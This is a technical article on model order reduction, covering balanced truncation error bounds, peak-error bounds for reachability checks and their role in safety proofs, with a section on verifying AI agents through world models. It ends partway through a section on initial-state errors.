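# Model order reduction and the use of simplified models to verify AI

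## Full models, simplified models and what a safety proof needs

Model order reduction replaces a large mathematical model of a physical system with a smaller one that responds to inputs in nearly the same way. The large model, which serves as the reference, is called the full-order model, and the smaller one is the reduced-order model. Engineers reduce models mainly to save computing time, and the savings can be large. For example, they have cut a model of an F-16 fighter aircraft from over 2.1 million variables to 90. A safety proof, unlike most uses of a reduced model, can't tolerate an occasional bad prediction. Anyone who uses a reduced model to prove something about a machine therefore has to know how large the model's error can be and what that error is measured against.

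### A room as a state-space model

Control engineers call the system they want to control the plant. A heated room will do as an example. A model of it has to track the air temperature, but the air alone is not enough, because a wall that has soaked up sun all afternoon goes on warming the room after dark. Let Ta be the temperature of the air, Tw that of the wall, To that of the outdoors, and q the power of the heater. The heat balances are then

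```
ca Ta' = (Tw − Ta)/R1 + q
cw Tw' = (Ta − Tw)/R1 + (To − Tw)/R2
```

where the prime means rate of change over time, ca and cw are heat capacities, and R1 and R2 are resistances to heat flow. Now collect the two temperatures into a state x = (Ta, Tw), the outside influences into an input u = (q, To), and call the quantity of interest the output, y = Ta. Both equations fit into one form:

```
x' = Ax + Bu,    y = Cx
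```

This is a linear state-space model. The matrix A describes how the states affect each other, B describes how the inputs affect the states, and C maps the states to the outputs of interest. The state x is the information needed now, together with the future inputs, to calculate the model's future behavior. The number of entries in x is the order of the model.

Models of real buildings need more than two states. *Thermal circuits assembling and state-space extraction for modelling heat transfer in buildings* (Ghiaus and Ahmad, 2022) divides each wall into slices, each with its own temperature, and uses 49 states for one living room and 109 for the seven-room ground floor of a test house in Germany. *Time-Varying Linear Model Approximation* (Berthomieu and Boyer, 2012) models a flat in Réunion as five connected zones of order 33, 36, 37, 68 and 28, for a total of 202 states. The occupants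 care about only a handful of these temperatures, so a reduced model can aim to reproduce just those.

### What the proof has to show

Suppose the room stores medicines that spoil above 26 °C. The question is whether the air can ever get that warm, given any starting temperatures in some range and any weather and heating within stated limits. A simulation answers this for one start and one run of weather. A proof has to cover all of them at once, and the object that does so is the reach set: all states the plant can attain. For a linear plant, Han and Krogh, in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems Using Reduced-Order Models*, define the reach set at time t as every value of

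```
x(t) = e^(At) x0 + ∫ e^(A(t−τ)) B u(τ) dτ    (τ from 0 to t)
```

as x0 ranges over the allowed starting states and u over the allowed input signals. The first term is what becomes of the starting state if nothing acts on the plant, and the integral adds up the effects of the input so far. Multiplying by C turns this into the set of reachable outputs, and taking the union over a stretch of time gives everything the output can do in that stretch.

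A safety specification is then a condition on that set. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the results of a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools, write it like this for reachable outputs Y(t) and unsafe sets U1 to Uw:

```
Y(t) ∩ (U1 ∪ … ∪ Uw) = ∅    for all t from 0 to tf
```

For the medicines there is one unsafe set, all air temperatures above 26 °C.

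Verification tools usually compute a set larger than the true reach set, called an over-approximation, because computing the exact set takes too much computation or is impossible. The exact problem is undecidable in general for hybrid automata, which are models that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. If the larger set misses the unsafe region, the true set does too. But the model may still be safe when the larger set overlaps that region, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the true set. An over-approximation can therefore prove a model safe but cannot prove it unsafe, as *Divide and Conquer* (2017) points out for hybrid systems.

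A check is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe when its assumptions hold. Even a check that returned "don't know" for every plant would be sound. A sound check can also declare an unsafe system safe if the model is wrong, because one of its assumptions is normally that the model is right.

### Why simplify at all

The reason is that the computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. The simplest way to cover all states is to lay a grid over them. With ten grid points per variable, the two-state room needs 100 points and the 49-state living room needs 10^49. Han and Krogh reported in 2004 that the computation needed for reachability analysis typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that the tools of the time could handle fewer than about six to eight.

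That is no longer true for linear plants. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, start from a target set, such as the unsafe region, and compute the states that lead into it by carrying whole sets, rather than grid points, through the equations. The computation their algorithms need grows only polynomially, and they analyse systems with well over a hundred states. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, reached one billion states in an extreme case by exploiting matrices that are mostly zeros and computing only the quantities used in the specification. In the 2026 competition, the faster of two tools needed 1,193 seconds for a heat-flow model with 125,000 states, and neither tool solved the version with a million. This benchmark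 is easy in some ways, because it has no inputs and no switching.

The nonlinear half of the competition, reported in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), used models that include a predator-prey system with two variables and a car under feedback control with ten. One tool took 6,432 seconds on the hardest setting of a chemical reaction with three variables, although a symbolic prover took only 0.2 seconds to prove a related property of the same reaction.

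The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation verification needs. For a large linear plant with a sparse matrix, an engineer should probably try checking the full model before reducing it. Reduction helps more when the matrix is dense, the controller switches, or the plant is nonlinear, though good error bounds are also harder to get for nonlinear plants.

### A good fit on average

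Han and Krogh object to doing the safety proof on a reduced model just because its curves agreed with the full model's in a number of simulations. They point out that engineers who work this way usually leave the remaining error out of the verification, and that a finite set of simulated trajectories guarantees nothing about any other trajectory. A property that holds for the reduced model may then fail for the original, which makes the check unsound.

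A small average error between the full and reduced models is not enough for a safety proof, because the error in a single run can still be large. Suppose the two models differ by 0.1 °C in 999 runs out of 1,000 and by 5 °C in the remaining run. The average difference is only 0.105 °C, but if the proof had a margin of 1 °C, that one run breaks it. The worst case also need not be among the thousand runs. The allowed inputs include every possible pattern of heating and weather within the limits, and the worst one may switch the heater in an unusual pattern that excites the very dynamics the reduction removed. The average is still useful for choosing between reduced models or estimating a heating bill, but the proof needs an error bound that holds for every allowed input, because the specification covers them all.

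### Reduction error and modelling error

Modelling error is the difference between the full-order model and the real system. Reduction error is the difference between the outputs of the reduced-order and full-order models under the same input. Berthomieu and Boyer measured both for the same flat. To measure modelling error, they sealed the doors and windows for seven days and compared the full-order model with thermometers in the living room. The largest difference was about 1.2 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.55 °C. To measure reduction error, they compared the reduced-order and full-order models over three days of simulation. The results differed by less than 0.2 °C, and the reduced-order model took a third of the computation time.

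In the medicine example, suppose the highest temperature in the reduced model's reach set is 25.0 °C. Adding 0.2 °C for reduction error gives 25.2 °C, so the full-order model stays below the limit of 26 °C. Adding another 1.2 °C for modelling error means the real room may reach 26.4 °C, so the medicines could spoil even though the proof about the model is correct.

Both figures are the largest differences observed over a few days, so neither is a bound. A theorem can provide a bound for the reduction error, the 0.2 °C. Berthomieu and Boyer cite one for balanced truncation, a method that deletes the states that matter least to the link between input and output. Such a theorem uses the matrices A, B and C to limit the reduction error for every input of a given size. No theorem of this sort can bound the modelling error, the 1.2 °C, because the matrices contain no information about whether the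 builders installed the insulation properly. Limits on modelling error have to come from measurements of the real system, plus some argument that it will continue to behave as it did when measured.

Adding detail to the full-order model doesn't reliably reduce modelling error. Ghiaus and Ahmad found errors of about 1 °C with their 49-state model of one room and about 2 °C with their 109-state model of the whole floor. The small model used measured temperatures for the neighbouring rooms, but the large one had to calculate them, and Ghiaus and Ahmad attribute the larger error to inaccuracies in those calculated temperatures.

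### World models, policies and the proposal for AI

The same problem arises for an AI agent that acts on its surroundings, but the terms are different. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For example, a thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C follows a very simple policy. A world model predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

Usage varies on whether a world model must take actions as input. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats candidate actions as an optional input to the prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) separates models that take the current action into account from models that don't, and explains that the latter average over the behaviour in the training data. A model that doesn't take the action into account has nothing corresponding to the matrix B. It may continue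 a video convincingly and still be useless for predicting what would happen if the agent turned left instead of right.

Many world models are latent models, whose states are learned, compressed encodings of observations. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. One neural network, the encoder, turns a camera image into a vector z. A second network takes z and a candidate action and predicts the next z. Feeding each prediction back into the second network produces a sequence of predicted states, and a planner scores a plan by comparing the last state with the encoded goal. According to *World Models* (2026), predicting compressed states typically takes less computation than predicting pixels and is more useful for planning.

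A latent model trained on recordings resembles a reduced-order model in that a few variables stand in for many. But a reduced-order model is derived from a full-order model with explicit equations, so an engineer can write down both models and define the error as the difference between them. A latent model generally has no full-order model behind it. It can only be compared with the environment, which leaves reduction error and modelling error combined, with no A, B and C from which to bound any part of the total. The recordings may also miss important cases. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

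*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a formal proof, otherwise with something weaker such as a bound on the probability of a violation. The guarantee therefore applies to the real world only as far as the model describes it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. They allow it to be simpler than the world, and note that a more abstract set of states may make verification easier but predictions less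 accurate. Their examples range from a trained black-box simulator, which they rate low, to a formally verified "sound abstraction" of physical laws, in which every behaviour of the detailed dynamics has a counterpart.

The British research agency ARIA runs a programme that began from these ideas. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme was keeping the models, specifications and certificates, but that the agency had moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also thought a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such checks had become less likely.

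For a linear plant, engineers follow a fairly settled procedure. They reduce the model, bound the reduction error in a form that a safety check can use, and enlarge the small model's reach set by that bound. If the enlarged set touches the unsafe region, they refine the model. The problem is harder when the plant is nonlinear or known only through data, and harder again when the system to be simplified is a neural network. It is harder still when the simplified model is itself learned, even with the agent's policy held fixed. In the hardest case, the agent uses the learned model to choose its own actions, and this case is the closest to what the guaranteed safe AI proposal would have to cover.

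## Reducing a linear model by balanced truncation

Balanced truncation, which Moore introduced in 1981, ranks the states of a linear model and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. A state ranks high only if it both responds to the input and affects the output. In a model of a heated room, a slice of wall is a good candidate for deletion if the heater and the weather barely warm it, or if its temperature hardly affects the air temperature.

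### How the Gramians measure a state

Two matrices, called Gramians, quantify this. Both use the energy of a signal, meaning the integral of its square over time, which need not be physical energy.

The controllability Gramian, P, measures how easily the input can drive the plant to a given state. Suppose the plant starts at rest and there is no time limit. Of all the inputs that bring it to the state x0, the cheapest has energy x0ᵀP⁻¹x0. The observability Gramian, Q, measures how visible a state is. If the plant starts in x0 and the input stays at zero, the output from then on has energy x0ᵀQx0. Rahn (2001), in *A Balanced Truncation Primer*, pictures each Gramian as an ellipsoid whose long axes point towards the states that are easiest to reach or to see. The formulas are

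```
P = ∫ e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt
Q = ∫ e^(Aᵀt) Cᵀ C e^(At) dt        (t from 0 to ∞)
```

We can find P and Q by solving linear equations instead of evaluating these integrals directly. The derivative of the first integrand is A times the integrand plus the integrand times Aᵀ. For a stable model the integrand decays to zero, so integrating both sides gives AP + PAᵀ = −BBᵀ. This is a Lyapunov equation, a set of linear equations for the entries of P. Q satisfies a similar one.

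It is tempting to delete the states that are hardest to see and leave it at that. Rahn warns against this, because a state that is barely visible may be so easy to drive that it still dominates the output. Here is a small example:

```
x1' = −x1 + u,    x2' = −2 x2 + 100 u,    y = x1 + 0.05 x2
```

Deleting the second state would remove most of the response to a constant input, even though that state is 800 times less visible than the first as measured by the observability Gramian's diagonal entries (0.000625 against 0.5). Under a constant input of 1, the second state contributes 2.5 to the output and the first contributes only 1.

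The choice of units for the states causes the same problem. If an engineer records a wall temperature in thousandths of a degree instead of degrees, its entry in P grows by a factor of a million and its entry in Q shrinks by the same factor. The eigenvalues of the product PQ stay the same under any such change of coordinates, and their square roots are the Hankel singular values.

### The procedure

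Zhang and Li (2024), in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation*, give the computation in a form close to this one, for a full-order model with n states:

1. Solve AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0 for the two Gramians.
2. Factor them as P = SSᵀ and Q = RRᵀ, and compute the singular value decomposition SᵀR = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the Hankel singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ σn.
3. Change coordinates to z = Tx, with T = Σ^(−1/2)VᵀRᵀ. In the new coordinates both Gramians equal Σ, and engineers call the model balanced.
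4. Choose an order r at which there is a gap, σr > σr+1. Keep the first r entries of z and delete the rest.

In balanced coordinates the model splits into a part to keep, z1, and a part to delete, z2:

```
z1' = A11 z1 + A12 z2 + B1 u
z2' = A21 z1 + A22 z2 + B2 u
y   = C1 z1 + C2 z2
```

The reduced-order model is what remains after striking out everything that involves z2:

```
xr' = A11 xr + B1 u,    yr = C1 xr
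```

Balancing makes the two measures agree. Bringing the i-th balanced state to size 1 takes input energy 1/σi, and the state then produces output energy σi. For a singular value of 0.01, an input energy of 100 produces an output energy of 0.01. The ranking no longer depends on the units of the states, but it still depends on the units of the inputs and outputs. If the inputs to a room model are heater power in watts and outdoor temperature in degrees, dividing each input by its largest allowed value first makes sense, because otherwise the choice of watts or kilowatts affects which states are kept.

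### The error bound

The theorem limits the H-infinity error. Take the square root of a signal's energy as its size. The H-infinity error is then the largest possible ratio of the size of the output error, y − yr, to the size of the input u, over all inputs of finite energy. There is an equivalent description in terms of sine waves. A linear model answers a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, and the transfer function

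```
G(s) = C (sI − A)⁻¹ B,    evaluated at s = iω
```

gives its amplitude and phase at frequency ω. For one input and one output, the H-infinity error is the largest gap between the transfer functions of the two models over all frequencies.

Suppose the full-order model is stable, and contains no state that the input cannot reach or the output cannot reveal. If σr > σr+1, the reduced-order model is stable too, and its H-infinity error satisfies

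```
σr+1  ≤  H-infinity error  ≤  2 × (sum of the distinct discarded σ's)
```

A repeated discarded Hankel singular value counts only once in the upper bound on the error. Embree, Gugercin and Reiter (2022), in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, credit the stability result to Pernebo and Silverman and the upper bound to Enns, who published it in 1984. Glover (1989), in *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations*, cites his own 1984 paper and Enns for showing that balanced truncation comes close to the best possible H-infinity error.

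The upper bound can be computed before building any reduced model, because it needs only the singular values. An engineer can therefore set the tolerable error first and use the bound to choose the order, as Rahn suggests. The lower and upper bounds can be far apart, though. If a hundred distinct discarded values all lie close to 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the error is between about 0.01 and about 2.

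### Why the bound holds

The proof removes one distinct singular value at a time and adds up the errors. *Type II balanced truncation for deterministic bilinear control systems* (2017) calls this a common idea and uses it for a wider class of models. For a linear model, each step takes only a few lines.

Let σ be the smallest singular value, and let z2 hold the states that belong to it. Combine the full and reduced states into a difference and a sum, and write h for the terms that the reduction leaves unbalanced:

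```
d = (z1 − xr, z2)        d' = A d + (0, h)
m = (z1 + xr, z2)        m' = A m + 2 B u − (0, h)
h = A21 xr + B2 u        y − yr = C d
```

Now follow the quantity V = dᵀΣd + σ² mᵀΣ⁻¹m over time. The Lyapunov equation for Q shows that the first term changes at the rate −|y − yr|² + 2σ z2ᵀh. The equation for P shows that the second term grows at a rate of at most 4σ²|u|² − 2σ z2ᵀh. The terms with h cancel, which leaves

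```
V'  ≤  4σ² |u|² − |y − yr|²
```

They cancel because balancing gives both Gramians the same σ in the deleted block. V is never negative, and it starts at zero if both models start at rest. Integrating therefore shows that the error energy up to any moment is at most 4σ² times the input energy up to that moment. Taking square roots gives the factor 2σ.

Truncation can be repeated because the truncated model is also balanced, with the remaining singular values on the diagonal of its Gramians. Stanford's *Balanced Truncation and Model Reduction* (2001) shows this from the top-left blocks of the two Lyapunov equations. Each step adds an error of at most twice the value removed, and the total error is at most the sum of these errors.

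### A three-state example

Consider a model with singular values σ of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, where B is a column of three ones, C is a row of three ones, and each entry of A is −1/(σi + σj). This is a simple case of a general method that Embree and colleagues use to build models with chosen singular values.

```
      −0.500   −0.909   −0.990
A  =  −0.909   −5.000   −9.091
      −0.990   −9.091  −50.000
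```

The model is already balanced, because entry (i, j) of AΣ + ΣAᵀ + BBᵀ is −(σi + σj)/(σi + σj) + 1 = 0. The equation for Q is the same, since A is symmetric and C is the transpose of B. Reducing the model therefore means deleting the last row and column, or the last two of each. The order-1 model is xr' = −0.5xr + u with yr = xr.

Hold the input at 1 and wait for the output to settle. The settled value, the steady-state gain, is −CA⁻¹B.

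| Order | Steady-state gain | Error at steady state | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (full) | 2.22 | | |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.02 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 2 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.22 |

The H-infinity error is at least as large as the error at any frequency, including frequency zero, which corresponds to a constant input. By the theorem, it is no larger than the bound. In both reductions the error at frequency zero equals the bound, so the H-infinity errors are exactly 0.02 and 0.22.

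If the tolerance were 0.05, an engineer would stop at order 2. Under a constant input of 1, the order-1 model settles too low, at 2.00 instead of the full-order model's 2.22. Someone who checked only the reduced model against an upper limit of 2.1 would wrongly declare the full-order model safe.

### When the bound is exact

Engineers call a model state-space symmetric if A is symmetric and B is the transpose of C. If such a model has one input and one output, the truncation error equals the bound at every order. Some real plants have this form, including the two-state room from earlier, if the heater is its only input, the air temperature is its output, and each temperature is multiplied by the square root of the corresponding heat capacity.

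Embree and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a larger class of single-input, single-output models. They attach a sign, +1 or −1, to each Hankel singular value and show that the bound is exact whenever all the discarded values have the same sign. The bound is therefore always exact when truncation discards only one value.

In a model where the input has no instantaneous effect on the output, each state adds 2σ to the steady-state gain if its sign is positive and subtracts 2σ if negative. Truncation doesn't change the contributions of the states it keeps. In a test model of Embree and colleagues, the singular values are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with signs +, +, − and −. Deleting the last two states gives an error of 0.22, which equals the bound. Deleting the last three gives an error of 1.78, below the bound of 2.22, because their contributions partly cancel (2 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 1.78).

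With several inputs, the upper bound may be less tight. *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems* (Opmeer and Reis, 2014) shows that, for a class of models that includes symmetric ones, the error is at least twice the sum of the discarded values, counting repeats, divided by the number of inputs. With five inputs and no repeated values, the true error is therefore at least a fifth of the upper bound.

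Because the bound is exact, a better proof cannot tighten it, so if it is too large for the safety margin, the reduced model is too crude. Glover gives a hard case, a model whose time constants span eight orders of magnitude, and notes that on examples of this type the error of balanced truncation is exactly twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values.

In a variant of balanced truncation, the engineer sets the weak states' rates of change to zero and solves for their values instead of deleting them. Embree and colleagues call this singular perturbation balancing, and it has the same error bound. Every rate of change is zero at steady state, so the reduced model reproduces the steady-state gain exactly. In the three-state example, the order-1 model made this way settles at 2.22. The error of 0.22 appears for very fast inputs instead, because the reduced model contains a direct term,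 0.22u, that responds instantly. This method is probably the better choice for modelling a room during a week-long heatwave, and a worse one for a plant exposed to rapid vibration.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a linear model whose matrices are known exactly, and it covers only the reduction error.

The full-order model must be stable, since otherwise the Gramian integrals diverge. A room that leaks heat meets this condition, while a plant that falls over without a controller may meet it only when modeled together with that controller. Rahn mentions extensions to unstable models, but the standard result doesn't cover them. The theorem also requires an infinite time horizon, and Rahn points out that Gramians computed over a finite horizon don't lead to this bound.

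The theorem requires both models to start at zero, which lets the proof set V to zero at the start, but a safety specification usually allows a range of starting states. The theorem also bounds the energy of the error over time, while checking a temperature limit requires a bound on the peak error. The result can be used in a safety check only with further bounds that cover the other starting states and the peak error.

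For quadratic-bilinear models and models driven by random noise, an engineer can still compute singular values and delete the weak states, but twice the sum of the discarded values is no longer a guaranteed bound on the error. Quadratic-bilinear models are nonlinear because their equations contain products of states with each other and with the inputs. *Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems* (2026) derives an error bound for such models, but leaves open whether small discarded singular values make that bound small. *Infinite-dimensional bilinear and stochastic balanced truncation with error bounds* (2018) cites a counterexample showing that models driven by random noise do not obey a bound proportional to the discarded values.

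### Large models and approximate Gramians

A further assumption is that the Gramians are exact, which is routinely untrue for large models. Computing exact Gramians for a model with n states takes time proportional to n³ and storage proportional to n². This is easy for the 202-state model of the flat in Réunion, but for a model with a million states, a single Gramian has 10¹² entries and takes up about 8 terabytes.

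Engineers get around this because Gramians of large models usually have very few significant directions. They compute thin factors, with perhaps a hundred columns instead of a million, and use these in place of S and R in the procedure above. The reduced models tend to be good, but Zhang and Li point out that the classical bound assumes exact Gramians, so it doesn't strictly apply to models made this way. They add that the shortcut could go wrong because the procedure depends on the product SᵀR, and in an unlucky case the approximation discards weak directions of one factor that line up with strong directions of the other.

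For a safety proof, it matters most that the error bound is not underestimated. The usual algorithms approximate the Gramians from below, and Zhang and Li prove that the computed singular values are then never larger than the true ones. The thin factors also yield only some of the values. An engineer who puts the computed values into the formula may therefore get a number smaller than the true bound.

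Zhang and Li partly solve this problem by bounding the extra error that comes from using approximate Gramians. They assume that both Gramians are accurate to within some small ε and that the gap between σr and σr+1 is large enough compared with the resulting errors. They bound the extra error in the H2 norm, which is the size of the response to a sudden impulse, and in the Hankel norm, which measures how strongly past inputs can affect the output after the input has stopped. Both bounds are of order ε^(1/4), which they call "pretty disappointing". Gramians accurate to 10⁻¹² would give a term of 10⁻³ multiplied by constants that depend on the model and may be large.

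Neither of these is the H-infinity norm, but a Hankel-norm bound can be converted into an H-infinity bound. By a lemma in Glover's tutorial, the H-infinity norm of a stable model with no direct term is at most twice the sum of its Hankel singular values. The difference between the exactly and the approximately truncated models has at most 2r states, and none of its Hankel singular values exceeds its Hankel norm. Its H-infinity norm is therefore at most 4r times its Hankel norm. For r = 20 that factor is 80, so an extra Hankel-norm error of 0.001 adds at most 0.08 to the H-infinity error.

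The engineer would also need an upper limit on the true discarded values. Under Zhang and Li's estimates, each one could exceed its computed value by roughly √ε, up to constants. With ε = 10⁻¹² and a million states, these excesses could add up to about 1. A rigorous a priori bound for a very large model may therefore be vacuous even when the reduced model is excellent. In such cases, it seems better to bound the error of the finished reduced model directly.

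### Optimal Hankel-norm reduction and Krylov methods

Balanced truncation doesn't produce the best reduced model of a given order. Megretski (2004) notes in *Fundamentals of Model Order Reduction* that no efficient solution is known for the most natural formulation of the reduction problem. The problem becomes solvable if the error is measured in the Hankel norm instead.

Adamjan, Arov and Krein showed in 1971 that the smallest Hankel-norm error of any stable model of order r is exactly σr+1. In 1984, Glover described all the models that attain it. Since the H-infinity error is never smaller than the Hankel-norm error, no reduction method can achieve an H-infinity error below σr+1. In the three-state example, no order-1 model has an H-infinity error below 0.1, and balanced truncation gives 0.22.

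Optimal Hankel-norm reduction has its own H-infinity error bound. Megretski (2004), in *Hankel Optimal Model Order Reduction*, gives it as the sum of the distinct discarded values, which is half the bound for balanced truncation. For the order-1 model in the example, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.11, close to the lower limit on the error. However, many models share the optimal Hankel-norm error, and the H-infinity bound holds only for a specially chosen one.

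A model with a single state shows how a constant term can halve the error. Let x' = −x + u and y = x, so that the only singular value is 0.5. Deleting the state leaves a model that always outputs zero, and the H-infinity error is 1. Replacing the state with the constant rule yr = 0.5u gives an error of 0.5 at every frequency. The rule's output is too large for fast inputs and too small for slow ones by the same amount. The Hankel norm measures only the output after the input has stopped, so it doesn't depend on the constant, which has to be chosen separately.

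The algorithm in *Hankel Norm Approximation* starts from the balanced model. The engineer picks σr+1, uses it to transform the remaining matrices, splits the result into stable and unstable parts, and keeps the stable part as the reduced model. This takes more work than deleting rows and columns, but halving the guaranteed error may be worth it when the safety margin is tight.

Krylov methods use the transfer function instead of the Gramians. They build a small model whose transfer function matches the full model's at a few chosen points s. This only requires solving linear systems whose matrix is A shifted by a multiple of the identity, which is fast when A is mostly zeros. Zhang and Li describe these methods as more efficient for large models but with accuracy local to the chosen points, whereas balanced truncation has an error bound that covers all frequencies.

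The best-known way to choose the points is the iterative rational Krylov algorithm, or IRKA, which Gugercin, Antoulas and Beattie published in 2008. It builds a reduced model that matches the value and slope of the full model's transfer function at some starting points. It then moves the points to the mirror images of the reduced model's poles, the values of s at which its transfer function becomes infinite, and repeats until the points stop moving. The final model satisfies a necessary condition for the smallest H2 error. IRKA often converges quickly in experiments, but convergence proofs cover only special cases, such as symmetric models, and guarantee only a local optimum. IRKA provides no error bound, so an engineer using its model in a safety proof has to bound the error after building the model.

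## Bounding the error in the form a safety check can use

The balanced truncation theorem bounds the energy of the output error, which is a total over time, but medicines that spoil above 26 °C can spoil in one hot hour even if the rest of the week was cool. To check a temperature limit like this on a reduced-order model, an engineer has to bound the peak error, the largest value the output error can reach at any moment for inputs of bounded size.

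### Why an energy bound is too weak

The first two states of the three-state example make a convenient test case:

```
A  =  −0.500   −0.909        B = (1, 1)ᵀ
      −0.909   −5.000        C = (1, 1)
```

The Hankel singular values are 1 and 0.1. Deleting the second state leaves the reduced model xr' = −0.5xr + u with yr = xr. Its H-infinity error is exactly 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Suppose the input stays between −1 and 1 for 100 time units. Its energy is at most 100, so the theorem limits the error energy to 0.2² × 100 = 4. A constant error of 0.2 would reach this limit, but so would an error of 2 that lasts for one time unit after 99 time units with no error. The energy limit also grows with time, so it restricts the peak error less the longer the plant runs. Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger (2025) likewise argue in *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered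 signals* that H-infinity bounds are well suited to analysing stability but don't limit the error at each point in time.

### The exact peak error

Feed the same input to both models and subtract their outputs. The result is itself a linear model, the error system, whose state consists of x and xr together. Its impulse response is the error that remains at time t after a sudden unit kick at time zero:

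```
he(t) = C e^(At) B − Cr e^(Ar t) Br
```

If both models start at zero, the error at time t is the sum of what remains of all earlier inputs. With ū as the largest allowed size of the input, this gives

```
y(t) − yr(t)  =  ∫ he(t−τ) u(τ) dτ        (τ from 0 to t)

|y(t) − yr(t)|  ≤  ū ∫ |he(s)| ds         (s from 0 to t)
```

Han and Krogh use this formula in their reachability procedure. With one input and one output, no smaller bound can hold for all inputs. If the input switches between ū and −ū to match the sign of he(t−τ), every contribution to the error is positive and the error equals the bound.

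In the two-state example, the error's impulse response h_e is positive until time 0.30, negative until 2.66 and positive from then on. The three areas between the curve and the time axis are about 0.11, 0.20 and 0.29. Under a constant input of 1 they partly cancel, and the error settles at 0.11 − 0.20 + 0.29 = 0.20. The worst input stays at 1 until 2.66 time units before the moment of interest, drops to −1, and returns to 1 for the last 0.30. The three areas then add together, giving an error of 0.5985 when calculated from the unrounded areas. The true peak error is therefore three times the H-infinity error, and testing the reduced model only with constant inputs would not reveal it.

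The time horizon matters too. Over the first 2.66 time units only the first two areas count, and the error cannot exceed 0.31.

If the input varies around a value far from zero, splitting it into a constant and a variation gives a much smaller bound. If the input in the example stays between 0.8 and 1, it equals 0.9 plus a variation of at most 0.1. The constant causes an error of at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the variation adds at most 0.1 × 0.5985 = 0.06. The total is 0.24, compared with 0.5985 from the formula with ū = 1.

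Sometimes the specification limits the energy of the input instead of its size. For this case, Pontes Duff and Kürschner (2019), in *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation*, bound the largest output error of models that advance in discrete time steps and start at zero. The bound is the square root of the input energy times the square root of the summed squares of the error system's impulse response. They compute the second factor from Gramians that cover only the chosen time horizon, so the bound holds even when one of the models is unstable. In the two-state example, the continuous-time version of the second factor is 0.31. The bound is a poor choice when only the size of the input is known. An input between −1 and 1 can have energy 100 after 100 time units, which gives a bound of 3.1 instead of 0.5985.

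### A bound from the Hankel singular values

An a priori bound is one that an engineer can compute before building the reduced model. For the peak error, such a bound exists with the form

```
peak error  ≤  ū × c × [ (2r+1) σr+1 + (2r+3) σr+2 + … + (2n−1) σn ]
```

where c is a constant, n the order of the full model and r that of the reduced one. Han and Krogh print it with c = 4. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, print it with c = 2. Both papers cite the textbook by Obinata and Anderson, *Model Reduction for Control System Design*. The result probably goes back to Lam and Anderson (1992), *L1 impulse response error bound for balanced truncation*, which presents an easily computed a priori bound on exactly this integral.

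In the two-state example, c = 2 gives 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, just above the true 0.5985. The close match is a coincidence, as a small change to the model shows. Raise the second entries of B and C from 1 to 10, and change A so that the model stays balanced with the same singular values:

```
A  =  −0.500     −9.091      B = (1, 10)ᵀ
      −9.091   −500.000      C = (1, 10)
```

The order-1 model is the same as before, but the peak error for inputs between −1 and 1 is now about 0.78. The formula with c = 2 still gives 0.6, so that version is false. With c = 4 it gives 1.2.

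A short derivation shows that 4 is always enough. First, for any stable model, substitute t = 2s and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with all integrals running from zero to infinity:

```
∫ |C e^(At) B| dt  =  2 ∫ |C e^(As) · e^(As) B| ds
                   ≤  2 √( ∫ |C e^(As)|² ds ) √( ∫ |e^(As) B|² ds )
                   =  2 √(trace Q) √(trace P)
```

In balanced coordinates both traces equal the sum of the Hankel singular values. The integral is therefore at most twice that sum.

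Deleting one state reduces the model from order j to order j−1. The error system for this step has 2j−1 states. Its H-infinity norm is at most 2σj, and so is each of its own Hankel singular values. The integral of its absolute impulse response is therefore at most 2 × (2j−1) × 2σj = 4(2j−1)σj. Adding these bounds over all the steps gives the formula with c = 4.

If both models are stable, the first inequality also turns any H-infinity error bound into a peak bound, whatever the reduction method. With one input and one output, the peak error for inputs of size 1 is between 1 and 2(n + r) times the H-infinity error. For a 49-state room model cut to five states, the upper factor is 108. A peak bound derived this way is therefore likely to be loose, and it is better to compute the integral itself where possible.

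### Errors from the initial state

All of this assumes that both models start at zero. In the two-state example the output is the sum of the two states, so if the deleted state starts at 0.3, the reduced model is wrong by 0.3 before any input has acted.

Because the models are linear, the error splits into two parts that an engineer can bound separately and add. One is the error with the true input and a zero start, which the integral covers. The other is the error with the true start and no input:

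```
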